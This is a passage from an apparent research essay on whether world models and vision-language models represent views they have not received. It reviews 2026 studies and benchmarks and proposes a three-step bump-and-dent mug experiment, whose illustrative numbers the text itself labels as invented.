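Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, fix the encoder before they train the predictor, so training the predictor cannot change the encoder's features. They build the encoder by training DINOv3 to imitate both a video model and a network that reconstructs scenes. Their robot controller predicts compressed features of the coming frames, a separate code for appearance, and the robot's next movements. It succeeded on 94.8 per cent of tasks in a simulated test that varied the camera, the lighting and the arrangement of objects.

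Phoenix nevertheless does not predict what a given movement would bring into view. Its predicted frames cannot depend on its planned movements, which themselves depend on those frames. The frames are a forecast of what will happen, so they are further from expected-appearance content than the output of Ghaemi and colleagues' network, which depends on a specified movement.

### What the evidence fixes and what regularities fill in

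A predicted view usually mixes surfaces the network has already processed with surfaces it has to generate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, using recordings from a car. They ask what the camera would have filmed if the car had braked. They consider only about a second, which leaves other drivers little time to react, so the surroundings develop as they did in the recording but the camera's viewpoint changes.

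Let H be the recording up to the point where the car might have braked, F what the camera filmed after that, a′ the alternative action, and w the state of the world. The right answer draws on the whole recording:

p(view | H, F, a′) = ∫ p(view | w, a′) p(w | H, F) dw

Driving models usually receive only H and a′, so they produce something else:

p(view | H, a′) = ∫ p(view | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

Suppose that, given H, there is a one-in-five chance that a car is about to pull out of a side street, and F shows it pulling out. The car is almost certain to appear under the first formula, but appears in only about one prediction in five under the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where they could replay the same events with different driving, and found that two driving models failed to reproduce what the camera would have recorded.

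Their remedy handles the surfaces the camera filmed separately from the rest of the new view. A depth program places each filmed pixel in three-dimensional space, and geometry determines where it would appear from the new position. The recording does not show the remaining areas, such as the space behind a bus, which might contain road, a kerb or another car. The driving model fills these in using what it has learned about streets, and any completion that fits the recording is admissible. This simple procedure came much closer to the real outcome than the models' direct predictions.

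If a network represents the distance to every visible surface of a mug, which is information about the current view, geometry is enough to work out most of the view from ten degrees further round. Drawing that view correctly is therefore weak evidence that the network represents more than the current view. Only predictions of the parts hidden in the first picture can test for that, and even an ideal network can only make a well-informed guess about those parts.

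### Whether the generated views could be one scene

A network's guess about a hidden part of a scene can be reasonable but wrong, so comparing it with the real scene is not always a fair test. Researchers can also check whether the network's guesses are consistent with one another. For example, two pictures of a mug are inconsistent if one shows a handle and the other shows none from a viewpoint where it should be just as visible.

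Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, examined the measures that people use for this. A common one, MEt3R, gives pairs of pictures to a trained reconstruction network, which estimates where each pixel lies in space. This determines which pixel in the second picture should show the same point. The measure then compares the features of the two pixels,

d = 1 − cosine similarity

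and averages d over the pixels and pairs. A low average is supposed to mean that the pictures are consistent.

To test such measures, Paul and colleagues assembled sets of 3 to 21 real pictures of one scene, then corrupted them by swapping in a picture from another scene, mixing several scenes together, adding patches of noise, or replacing everything with noise. The reconstruction networks VGGT, MASt3R, DUSt3R and Fast3R could all produce dense shapes from unrelated scenes, from copies of a single picture, and from pure noise. Measures built on these networks can therefore give high consistency scores even when there is no scene.

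This result does not undermine the finding that VGGT matched people at picking the odd one out, because Bonnen and colleagues relied on how confident VGGT was, not on whether it returned a shape. But a plausible reconstruction is not enough to show that a generator's views are consistent with each other.

The alternative that Paul and colleagues propose uses COLMAP, an older program that looks for matching points and rejects matches that no camera movement could explain. When the pictures do not fit together, it often fails outright, and the failure is informative. When it succeeds, it gives two depth estimates for a pixel, D_p from matching appearance and D_g from a stricter check across views. The pixel's score is

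q = 1 − |D_p − D_g| / (0.2 × D_g)

or 0 if this would be negative. With estimates of 2.1 and 2.0, q is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. A picture's score is the average q of its usable pixels multiplied by the share of pixels that are usable, so if half are usable and average 0.75, the picture scores 0.375. Scores of this kind correlated with people's judgements up to four times as strongly as MEt3R did. COLMAP can also fail on real scenes under difficult conditions, so a low score is not always the generator's fault.

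### When the camera turns back

Interactive world generators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produce video frame by frame as a user moves around. If the user turns away from a door and then turns back, the door should still be there. In November 2026, Si, Lyu and colleagues tested eight of these generators, including Genie 3, in *SceneMemBench*. In some trials the camera returned to a view it had already shown. In others it viewed the same part of the scene again from a new position, for example after moving forward and looking back.

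A generator may fail on the return because it has lost the scene or because its earlier frames had already drifted off course. To separate these causes, Si and colleagues recorded journeys through computer-rendered scenes, gave the six generators with public weights each recording up to the last turn, and had them generate only that turn. They also had all eight generators produce whole journeys. Recovering the scene from a new viewpoint was generally harder than returning to an old one, and a generator's strengths could differ markedly between the two kinds of trial.

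Other tests from 2026 also find that scenes do not reliably persist. *WorldMemBench* (2026) compares nine generators and reports that none is best on all four of its dimensions, and that scenes deteriorate further with each return. *R2M-Bench* (2026) points out that a generator whose picture hardly changes will score well on simple similarity, while a large camera movement can lower the score of one that returns successfully. It therefore compares each return with a pair of frames that are equally far apart in time but have no return between them. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) reconstructs the scene before and after the return, and gives a high score only if the old surfaces come back and few new ones have appeared.

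The generators' difficulty with new viewpoints would be expected if they relied partly on stored frames, much as Glennerster and Stazicker propose for the brain. A stored frame is enough for returning to an old view, but a new view also requires working out how the layout would look from there. The tests cannot confirm this explanation. *R2M-Bench* defines memory purely by behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism. A new view would also be harder for a generator with a scene model, since any errors in the model's geometry would show.

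### Represented in advance or computed on request

Most of these networks produce a new view only after a person or another part of the system specifies a place or a movement, which raises the question of whether the network already represented that view. The question hardly applies to Bear and colleagues' network, which receives the picture and the head movement together and so has no separate earlier state. It applies most clearly to the Generative Query Network, whose code for the scene is complete before the request arrives.

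There is a good argument that this code represents other views, because it appears to meet Harding's three conditions of correlation, use and the possibility of error. The generator gets all its information about a particular room from the code, so the code must carry whatever makes the view from behind differ between rooms. The generator also uses the code. When Eslami and colleagues took the code for a red sphere, subtracted the code for a blue sphere and added the code for a blue cylinder, the generator drew a red cylinder. The code can apparently also be wrong, since a network that had never processed a red sphere in training drew a red cylinder in its place 30 to 50 per cent of the time, although the mistake may partly lie in the generator.

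On this view, it does not matter that no picture exists until someone requests it. People also have many beliefs they have never put into words. Someone who has never compared 58 with 17 still believes that 58 is larger, because the answer is available as soon as the question arises. Seth's suggestion that counterfactual predictions may be latent relies on a similar idea.

The opposing argument is that a network can be able to produce a view without already representing it. A pocket calculator can produce 408 from 17 × 24, but nothing in it represents 408 before someone presses the keys. The size of the code also supports this argument. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and the code may have only 256, so it cannot be a list of pictures from every side. A short description of the room would be enough, and the generator, which is the same for every room, can supply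 the rules of perspective.

This objection is stronger for hidden objects. If a sphere completely hides whatever is behind it, the code does not specify what is there, and the random numbers z determine what the generator draws. Each request uses a new set of random numbers, so the generator could draw a blue cube from one side and a green cone from the other using the same code. Before a request, the code represents at most a range of possibilities, and the particular far side does not exist in any form until the generator draws it.

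The comparison with beliefs is weaker than it seems, because a person who has never compared 58 with 17 already grasps both numbers, and the answer follows from that. Similarly, a code that represents where the cube and the sphere are already determines how they look from behind, at least where nothing is left open. Representing the room's layout is enough to meet Harding's conditions, and the experiments can be explained without supposing that the code also represents views. The comparison with a calculator understates what the code does, since the code was trained to support other views and carries information specific to this room. It is reasonable to conclude that the Generative Query Network represents a scene in advance and computes how it looks from a particular viewpoint on request.

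The accuracy conditions used for the mug cannot settle what remains of the dispute. The hidden card separated the other-viewpoints reading from the whole-shape reading only because the whole-shape state concerned the mug alone, and a code for the entire scene would also be wrong about the card. The camera that freezes when it moves still separates expected-appearance content from the rest, but training on working cameras does not require a network to distinguish between how a scene looks from a place and what a camera would record there. Bear and colleagues' network would make a wrong prediction if given a picture from the faulty camera and a head movement, but without the movement it would make no prediction about what the camera would record.

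## Vision-language models asked about what is out of view

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model in words about a view it has not received, and score the answer. Psychologists put similar questions to people, and *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two levels. Level 1 questions are about whether someone standing elsewhere can see an object, which people judge quickly from the line of sight. Level 2 questions are about how the object would look to that person, and they take more effort because people have to set aside their own view and mentally rotate what they see. Both levels involve a viewpoint other than the camera's, so a model whose visual states represented other viewpoints might already contain the answer.

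### What the monkey sees

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) photographed printed cards with a toy monkey on the far side. In one item the card reads 81, and the model has to choose whether the monkey would see 18, 81, 78 or 87. The correct answer is 18, which is 81 turned through 180 degrees. Across 103 publicly available models, average accuracy was 9.0 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best model scored 33.9 per cent. About 76 per cent of all answers matched the view from the camera.

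Control tests on 24 of the models help explain this. The models correctly identified that the monkey's view differed from the camera's 90.4 per cent of the time, but when asked only to rotate the characters they scored 26.1 per cent, hardly better than chance. Models that were better at rotation were also better at the monkey question (a correlation of 0.75), while success at identifying that the views differed was unrelated to performance on it. A model that cannot turn a string of characters upside down would fail the monkey question regardless of how it represented the monkey's position.

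The item's scoring also doesn't match its scene. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would therefore see a blank card or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image in which a "d" looks like a "b". The scoring instead counts "p" as the correct answer for "d", which is how the letter would look from across a table if the card lay flat. Repeating the camera's view is wrong either way, but this mismatch may explain some of the low scores.

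### Combining a few views

MindCube, one of the tests that Aw and colleagues gave Ψ-0.6, has 21,154 questions that test whether a model can build a spatial layout from limited views, according to *SpatialMind* (2026). Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S-Mind*, illustrate this kind of problem with two snapshots of a room, one facing the window and one facing the door. The model has to combine the snapshots to work out that the window is on the left of someone who stands by the sofa and faces the shelf.

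Researchers often use a smaller version, MindCube-Tiny, which has 1,050 multiple-choice questions in three groups based on how the camera moved (*Spatial Harness*, 2026). In the Rotation group the camera turned on the spot, while in the Among and Around groups it photographed objects from different places. Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 42.3 per cent on MindCube in a somewhat different set-up (Gu, Li and colleagues, *ThinkMorph-SSL*, 2026). The table shows results that Fu and colleagues published in November 2026, with a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, for comparison. The last column is for ViewSpatial, a separate test of perspective taking.

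| Model | Among | Around | Rotation | MindCube-Tiny overall | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 89.8% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 90.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 86.8% | 98.5% | 84.2% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 83.9% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69.3% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 77.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39.8% | 57.2% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 41.6% |

The leading models of late 2026 can answer many questions about viewpoints other than the camera's. The change of viewpoint does not seem to explain their lower scores on ViewSpatial, because they did worse on questions from the camera's perspective than on questions from a person's. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.2 per cent on the camera questions and 60.6 per cent on the person questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.5 and 61.2 per cent.

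A model may reach a correct answer by reasoning in words, so the answer does not show that its visual state represented the other viewpoint. The model could identify which wall each snapshot shows, work out the order of the walls, and apply the rules for left and right. Each step would use only what the pictures show from the camera's own positions. The larger model that Yang and colleagues tested rarely made mistakes when given only a written description.

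Scores also depend on how a system organises its reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol scored 20.4 percentage points higher on MindCube within the agent framework of *SpatialBrain* (2026) than when it answered directly. In *Spatial Harness*, the system first estimated an explicit description of the scene from the pictures. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini then reasoned over that description and got 59.6 per cent right on MindCube-Tiny.

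One way to test whether a model represents a single underlying scene is to check whether its answers to several questions about the scene are consistent. In *CVT-Bench*, Aakur (2026) asked five models how objects would be positioned relative to each other from viewpoints up to a full circle around the scene, without showing those views. The models were often right about individual relations but frequently gave sets of answers that no arrangement of the objects could satisfy. For example, a model might say that the cup is left of the plate, the plate is left of the jug, and the jug is left of the cup. Giving the models the objects' positions as text made their answers more consistent on average but did not eliminate the contradictions.

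Such inconsistency is evidence that the models do not read all their answers from one accurate layout. It does not show that they have no layout, since people in the virtual-reality experiment that Glennerster and Stazicker cite also made judgements of distance that could not all be true. The failures in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) suggest a more specific cause. When asked about a new viewpoint, models sometimes kept left and right as they appeared in one of the pictures, or only swapped them, instead of rotating the whole layout.

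### Counting what is hidden

Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURE*, asked models to count objects in a regular pattern that continues behind a black box. In one photograph, cans stand in three rows of four. The box leaves only the top row and the left-hand column visible, so a model has to infer six hidden cans from the six it can see. If y is the true number and ŷ the answer, the error is

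100 × |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ)

A model that answered 9 when the correct answer was 12 would have an error of 3/21, or 14.3 per cent. On 100 real photographs, the average error was 3.8 per cent for people and 14.1 per cent for GPT-4o, the best of four models from 2024. On simple computer-generated patterns, it was 0.9 per cent for people and 8.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

Most of GPT-4o's error on the photographs had little to do with hidden objects. Over the full set, its error was 14.8 per cent with the box and 13.3 per cent without it. When Pothiraj and colleagues supplied the coordinates of the visible objects as text, the error fell to 9.2 per cent, though the model still had to infer the hidden ones. Wrong totals may therefore come from miscounting the visible cans. The model may also reach a correct total by continuing a pattern of numbers. The researchers drew the box on the photograph afterwards,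 so a camera could not move around it. The task tests whether a model can infer hidden objects, but it involves no second viewpoint.

In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) added obstacles to photographs and asked models about the partly hidden objects, for example how many tyres a truck has (twelve). All 22 models they tested, including the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than people, and their descriptions of hidden parts became less accurate as more of the object was covered. As with many questions about partly hidden objects, a correct answer to the truck question could mean that the model represents the whole shape, but it could also come from general knowledge about trucks.

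### Training on view prediction

If answering these questions depends on anticipating other views, practice at predicting those views should improve the answers. Wu, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Render to Reason* (October 2026) on a model with 4 billion parameters. They gave it five frames from a video and the camera position of a sixth, unseen frame. The model had to predict whether each cell in a 256-cell grid of the unseen frame contained mainly floor, wall, table or one of a few other categories. It labelled 67.0 per cent of the cells correctly. Copying the layout of whichever input frame matched best would have given 57.6 per cent, so the model made some allowance for the camera's movement.

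The researchers also gave the model geometric features from VGGT, the reconstruction network that matched people at picking the odd one out. They then tested it on MindCube-Tiny, which they had not used in training.

| Version of the model | Rotation | Among | Around | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5% | 35.8% | 42.0% | 37.6% |
| Trained on spatial questions | 30.5% | 39.3% | 48.4% | 39.8% |
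| Same, with geometric features | 37.0% | 38.2% | 34.4% | 37.1% |
| Same, with geometric features and view prediction | 32.0% | 41.5% | 50.8% | 41.9% |

Adding geometric features alone made the model worse overall, but adding view prediction more than offset the loss. Wu and colleagues argue that a model can answer most spatial training questions without geometry, so it never learns to combine the geometric features with the visual ones. Predicting an unseen view requires both, because the geometry determines which surfaces come into view and the visual features determine what they are.

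The final gain over training on questions alone is only 2.1 percentage points, or about 22 questions. On in-place rotation, the final model did worse than the original. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such camera movements in the training videos. This suggests that the model learned the kinds of movement it had practised, not a general way of taking up a new viewpoint. The model also does not produce a predicted view when it answers a question, because the components that would produce one are inactive. The practice may have improved the features that both tasks share without making the model anticipate any particular view.

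### Drawing the missing view

Some models can draw the view they need. Gu and colleagues trained one in November 2026 to alternate between writing and drawing, on exercises that included rotating an object, showing a scene from another side and joining pictures into a panorama. In one problem, the last picture was taken facing a wooden wall, and an earlier one shows a bottle. The model draws a panorama containing both and correctly answers that the bottle is to the right.

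The trained model scored 60.4 per cent on MindCube, compared with 29.7 before training when it reasoned in words and 34.7 when it answered directly, but its training included the same kind of task. On two other spatial tests, OmniSpatial and SpatialViz, it scored 45.3 and 33.2 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's direct answers (45.8 and 33.6). Gu and colleagues report large gains on these two tests because they compare the trained model with the untrained one reasoning in words, which often ran out of space before answering. The scores also combine the effects of all the exercises, so they do not measure the separate contribution of drawing a rotated object.

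There is some evidence that the model uses its drawings. On the MMSI test, it answered the same problems correctly 31.3 per cent of the time when it drew something and 18.5 per cent when it did not. The model chose when to draw, so this difference could have another cause. But it was also wrong more often when the drawing had a serious defect (67.8 per cent of the time, against 47.4 per cent otherwise). In one case it left a desk out of a panorama, drew a sofa twice, and then gave the wrong direction.

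Before training, even a correct drawing helped the model little. On 500 spatial questions, it got 47.4 per cent right by reasoning in words and 41.2 per cent when forced to draw first. Replacing its drawing with the correct picture raised the latter score only to 42.0 per cent. Evidently, a model can have a picture of another view without being able to use it. Once the drawing is part of the input, the model can also answer from it by representing only what the drawing shows, as the current-view reading says.

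### Sound features behind wrong answers

A wrong answer can also mislead, because the fault may lie in how the language model uses the visual features. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, used interventions to find where models keep track of left and right. In one experiment, a picture shows three coloured squares in a row, with, say, red on the left and blue on the right, and the model has to name the colour to the left of the middle square. The researchers replaced the features of the red square with those of a red square on the right of another picture, and made the opposite change to the blue square. This reversed the information about position but kept the colours the same.

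Changing only the squares' features did not reliably affect the answer, but when the researchers also replaced the strips of background around them, the model's answer switched from red to blue. The model evidently relied on position information that the image encoder spreads over the background. This fits Ding's failure to turn a generated view by editing two spheres. When the researchers removed the order from the encoder's features, the language model could also rebuild some of it by itself.

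Cui and colleagues strengthened the position signal across whole photographs of everyday scenes. This corrected 40 per cent of one model's wrong answers and 54 per cent of another's, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for random changes of the same kind. In many of these failures, then, the encoder had supplied usable position information, but too weakly to determine the answer. All the relations tested were between objects visible in the current view.

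Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found a similar gap with diagrams of lettered shapes joined by arrows. One model correctly identified which way an arrow pointed between A and B 53.9 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, but linear probes could decode the direction from its features at better than chance. Part of this evidence is weak because the researchers report the best result from many positions in the picture, and the best of many guesses will often beat chance. Erasing the features also could not show whether the model used them, because its answers were already close to guessing. For properties the model answered well, such as a shape's colour, erasing the decodable features often lowered accuracy sharply.

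Fu and colleagues found the same kind of gap for changes of viewpoint. They trained probes on several small models to decode where objects were relative to the camera. When the researchers rotated the decoded positions to the viewpoint in the question, they got the relation between two objects right 95.1 per cent of the time. When they instead decoded the relation directly as it would appear from the new viewpoint, at the point where the model first mentioned the objects in its answer, they got it right only 33.4 per cent of the time. The models represented the layout of the current view well but mostly failed to rotate it. On questions where the internal layout was rotated, 86 to 99 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 42 to 57 per cent on the rest.

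They then trained a model to make the turn internally. Whenever it names a viewpoint in its reasoning, it produces a few extra tokens whose features encode where each visible surface lies relative to that viewpoint. Probes could locate points from the new viewpoint 82.2 per cent of the time in this model, compared with at most 37.3 per cent in the others. Replacing these features with those for the unturned scene changed 20.9 per cent of the answers about imagined standpoints on MindCube-Tiny. Across all MindCube-Tiny questions, the replacement changed 9.1 per cent of answers, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random change of the same size.

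These features come closer to representing another viewpoint than anything found in the other question-answering experiments, because they carry information about that viewpoint and the model uses it. But they encode where surfaces lie, and don't necessarily indicate which surfaces would block others from view at the new viewpoint. The training also covered only surfaces visible in the pictures, so a handle at the back of the mug would be missing. The model also produces the turned layout only after it has named the new viewpoint.

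## A test that would tell the readings apart

To separate the readings, an experiment must involve a surface that is out of view and examine the network's state before anyone asks about another viewpoint. The three-step test proposed below combines methods that researchers have so far used for other purposes.

The object is a plain mug with a coin-sized mark on its back. The mark is a bump in one version and a dent in the other. A tiny lamp close behind the mug lights only its back, from the left or the right as seen from behind. The mug hides the mark and the lamp from anyone in front.

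### Step one: two mugs with the same front

Researchers would render two clips, one of the mug with the bump and one of the mug with the dent. In each, the camera starts in front of the mug, moves around to the back and returns along the same path, much as in some of the trials by Si and colleagues. The final frames of the two clips must be identical in every pixel, even after the network has resized and cropped them. If a probe can then identify the mug from the network's state at the last frame, that state contains information that is not in the current view.

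To test whether the network uses the difference, the researchers could copy the state from the bump clip into the network's processing of the dent clip and ask for the view from behind. If the network relied on the copied state, it would draw a bump on the dented mug.

An encoder that takes in one image at a time cannot pass this test, because identical front views give it identical features. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) makes the equivalent point about networks that predict the next screen of a phone app. In each of its 800 test pairs, the current screen and the user's next action are the same, but something hidden differs, such as the text on the clipboard. A network that receives only the screen and the action must make the same prediction for both members of a pair, so it cannot be fully right about both. Its error can be measured as surprise, −log₂ of the probability it gave to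 what then appeared. If bumps and dents are equally common, a network that receives only the front view can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a surprise of 1 bit every time.

After training on many mugs, a single-image encoder's features for a front view may still indicate that there is probably a handle behind. But this information comes from typical mugs and is the same for both mugs in the test. A person who had only ever seen the front would also fail step one, so failing it is no evidence that an image encoder represents only the current view.

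The closest existing experiment is by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. They rendered pairs of clips in which a ball either continues along its path or vanishes. They hid the path from V-JEPA 2, the video model that Assran and colleagues built, and had its predictor fill in the features of the hidden region. They then checked which of the two worlds the prediction resembled more:

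e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between the two

A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. In the middle-sized of three versions, e was positive in 92 per cent of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. Predictions were better when the ball had stopped moving before it was hidden, with a positive e in 41 per cent of scenes on average, but copying the last visible features would have given 97 or 98 per cent.

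The encoder kept much more than the predictor used. After a box closed over the ball, a linear probe on the box's features identified what was inside with at least 91 per cent accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The same kind of probe found the ball in the predictor's output in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. However, the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so the box's features can draw directly on the earlier frames in which the ball was visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore do not count this as a state that the network carries forward. A strict version of step one needs a network that can no longer access the early frames and so has to store any information it keeps from them.

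Elmieh, Tsai and colleagues built such a network in *Online Neural Space Time Memory for Dynamic Novel View Synthesis* (2026). It stores what it has processed in a small set of weights, which it updates as the video arrives. In one test, the network receives pictures of a person's front and back at the start, then only front views for the rest of a clip of about 50 seconds. It must then draw the back. Its drawings scored 20.7 decibels on a measure of similarity to the real picture, compared with 19.3 for a network without memory, which had only the front views to work from. The memory evidently carries some information about the back, such as the logo on a hoodie. But Elmieh and colleagues scored the pictures without examining the network's state, and they did not test pairs of people with identical fronts and different backs.

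A network that accepts camera movements as input may still lack a suitable memory. *MemoBench* (2026) compares five video generators that follow a specified camera path and finds that they differ considerably in how well they preserve objects that have left the view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports that 23 video models have the most trouble when the viewpoint changes and they must preserve a change in an object that stayed in place. A negative result in step one could therefore reflect poor memory, so researchers would first have to show that the network can remember a mark at all.

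### Step two: separating shape from looks

If the state encodes the difference between the bump and the dent, it may represent only the mug's shape, or also how the mug looks from behind. Decoding the view from behind is not enough to show which, because a powerful enough probe could compute that view from the shape and the lighting.

The lamp allows a fair comparison of the two. When lit from the left, a bump has a bright left edge and a dent has a bright right edge, because the dent's right wall faces the lamp.

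| Mark | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bump | left edge bright | right edge bright |
| Dent | right edge bright | left edge bright |

Let m be 1 for a bump and −1 for a dent, and let l be 1 for a lamp on the left and −1 for one on the right. The left edge is bright when m × l = 1. Suppose that the state contains m and l as two separate components. A linear probe can then compute only

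a × m + b × l + c

and answer "left" when the result is positive. In the two cases where the left edge is bright, the results add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. In the other two cases they also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore get more than three of the four combinations right, which is 75 per cent. If a linear probe does better than this, the state must contain something more than separate components for the shape and the lamp.

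That extra component might be an accident, since large networks mix their inputs in many ways and even one with random weights may contain some products of m and l. The researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, as Sanghavi did for depth.

They also need to find out whether the network uses the component. Let h be the state, h̄ its average over all scenes, and u the direction along which the probe reads the look, scaled to length 1. The edited state is

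h′ = h − ((h − h̄) · u) u

The researchers make this edit before they request any view, since a network may compute how an object looks from a given viewpoint only when someone requests that view. They then request the view from behind and measure how low a probability the network assigns to the correct picture. They also check whether a separate probe, or a language model attached to the network, can still distinguish the bump from the dent.

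If the network represents the appearance from behind in advance and relies on it, the edit should increase its surprise at that view but leave its judgements of shape intact. If it represents only the shape and the lighting, the edit should make little difference, and removing the component for shape should both increase the surprise and impair the shape judgements. Removing other components that vary as much, as in Ding's experiments, would show how much harm comes from editing itself.

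### Step three: changing what the camera will deliver

Gregory's demon would freeze a person's visual experience if they moved. A simulator can put the network's camera in a similar position while keeping the mug, the mark and the lamp exactly as they were. If the camera is at v and moves by d in scene s, it can deliver any of these pictures:

normal camera: render(s, v + d)

frozen camera: render(s, v)

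flipping camera: the mirror image of render(s, v + d)

If a mark's left edge looks bright from behind, its right edge will be bright in the picture the flipping camera delivers. The component found in step two should reverse under the expected-appearance reading, because the camera would now record something different, but stay the same under the other-viewpoints reading, because the mug's appearance from behind has not changed.

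Unlike the person in Gregory's story, the network has to learn about the fault. Otherwise its state would be the same with every camera, whatever that state represented. So the researchers first let the network move the camera around another object and receive the faulty pictures. They then show it the mug in a clip filmed by a camera on a rail, with no commands from the network and no fault, so every version of the experiment ends with the same frames.

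Some networks can learn about such changes from a short demonstration. In *Visual Calibration Enables World Models as Zero-Shot Simulators*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SyncWorld to predict video of a robot arm. The network receives a clip showing what each command does in the current set-up. During training, they randomly reversed, swapped or rescaled the numbers in the commands without changing the video, so the network could not assume that the same numbers always meant the same movement. In one set of simulated tasks it had not trained on, the demonstration raised the similarity between predicted and real video from 26.0 to 27.0 decibels.

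These changes affect where a command sends the arm. They do not affect how anything looks from a given place. The equivalent for a camera would be

reversed commands: render(s, v − d)

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) calls this kind of change actuator inversion. Actuator inversion would be a useful comparison because a network could learn that "left" now means "right" and still predict that each place will look as it did before. Only the frozen and flipping cameras break the link between a place and the picture the network receives from it, as the demon would.

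Step three can easily give a result of "no change" for the wrong reason. *Library of Hands* (Ahmad, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen networks that predict the effects of a robot's actions. A planner using one of these networks succeeded in 77.5 per cent of episodes, but in only 7.8 per cent when its commands were turned by 90 degrees. A separate program could work out the new mapping by finding the action that best explained the change between two images. It raised average success from 28.6 to 62.3 per cent on three simulated tasks with faults that came and went. But the correction stayed in the separate program, so the network's state for a given picture could not reflect it. Researchers running the test would first have to show that the network's own predictions take account of the faulty camera.

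A change in the network's state is also ambiguous, since the network may only have stored the fact that its camera is faulty, so step three concerns only the component for how the mug looks. A network could keep this component unchanged and combine it with the stored information about the camera to predict the next picture. This would be close to Gregory's own explanation of why we expect our experience to change when we move.

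The fault should not be present throughout training, because training with different controls can change what a network represents without making its states about those controls. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained encoders on pictures of a triangle and varied which of its movements the actions controlled. When the actions did not control rotation, the encoder discarded the triangle's orientation, and pictures reconstructed from its features showed a blurred blob. When the actions also controlled rotation, the reconstructions showed a sharp triangle. This supports the causal claim that sensorimotor contingencies shape what a system represents, but the properties the encoder represented were the triangle's present position and orientation.

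The comparison should also start from the same stored memory each time. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) does something similar with networks that steer through virtual buildings. It replays a recorded episode with an unexpected camera turn reversed from left to right, then restores the network's memory and checks that the original prediction returns unchanged.

### Predictions and an invented case

The table assumes that the network can remember the mark and has learned about the camera's fault.

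| Measurement | Current-view | Whole-shape | Other-viewpoints | Expected-appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the last frame differs between bump and dent | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing the component for the look raises surprise but leaves shape judgements intact | no | no | yes | yes |
| Component for the look reverses when the camera will flip its pictures | no such component | no such component | no | yes |

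All the numbers in this example are invented. A probe on a network's final state distinguishes the bump from the dent 93 per cent of the time, and swapping the states changes the mark the network draws in 90 per cent of trials. These results count against the current-view reading. A linear probe identifies the bright edge 88 per cent of the time, well above the 75 per cent limit, but only 55 per cent of the time in an untrained copy.

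Before any edit, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct picture from behind, which gives a surprise of −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits. Removing the component for the look from behind lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the surprise to 1 bit. Removing another component that varies as much raises it only to 0.36 bits. After the first removal, the shape probe is still right 92 per cent of the time. If the network had represented only the shape and the lamp, that removal would have left the surprise close to 0.32 bits.

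The network then learns that its camera flips pictures, and it predicts a flipped picture in 85 per cent of trials. In scenes where the left edge looks bright from behind, the old probe still outputs "left" 86 per cent of the time, which fits the other-viewpoints reading. A figure of 14 per cent would have fitted the expected-appearance reading. A figure near 50 per cent would have fitted neither, and might have meant only that learning about the flip had disturbed the state.

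### Objections

A critic could say that step one measures memory, not perception. The network has processed the back of the mug, so its state may contain a record of an earlier frame rather than of the mug as it is now. It would help to add a third clip in which a hand scrapes the bump off while the camera is still behind the mug, and the camera then returns to the front. A record of the earlier frame would still include the bump, but a state that represented the mug as it is now would not.

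Xie and Alanwar's experiments show that this control matters. They added a coin to videos of an open hand closing. In some clips the coin stayed, and in others it disappeared before the hand closed. A predictor trained only on hands with a coin and hands without one predicted a coin in 75 per cent of the clips where it had stayed and in all of the clips where it had disappeared. It had apparently learned to predict a coin if the hand had held one earlier. After Xie and Alanwar trained the encoder as well and included clips of the coin being removed, the network got both cases right in eight new clips.

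Even an up-to-date state might be more like a belief than a perception. A person who has walked round the mug and returned knows about the bump, whether or not the mug now looks as if it has one. Researchers could test whether something like the hollow half-ball illusion persists in a network, for example by checking whether early features still indicate a whole mug after the camera has shown that the back is missing.

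Another problem is that the edits in step two might raise the network's surprise just by putting it in a state it has never been in. The look follows from the shape and the lamp, so a state that keeps these but loses or reverses the look describes an impossible scene. Comparing the edit with others of the same size helps, but those edits may not produce contradictions. The researchers could also make the change gradually and check that predictions about the mug's front stay accurate. If surprise increased only for the view from behind, and increased with the size of the edit, general disruption would be a less plausible explanation.

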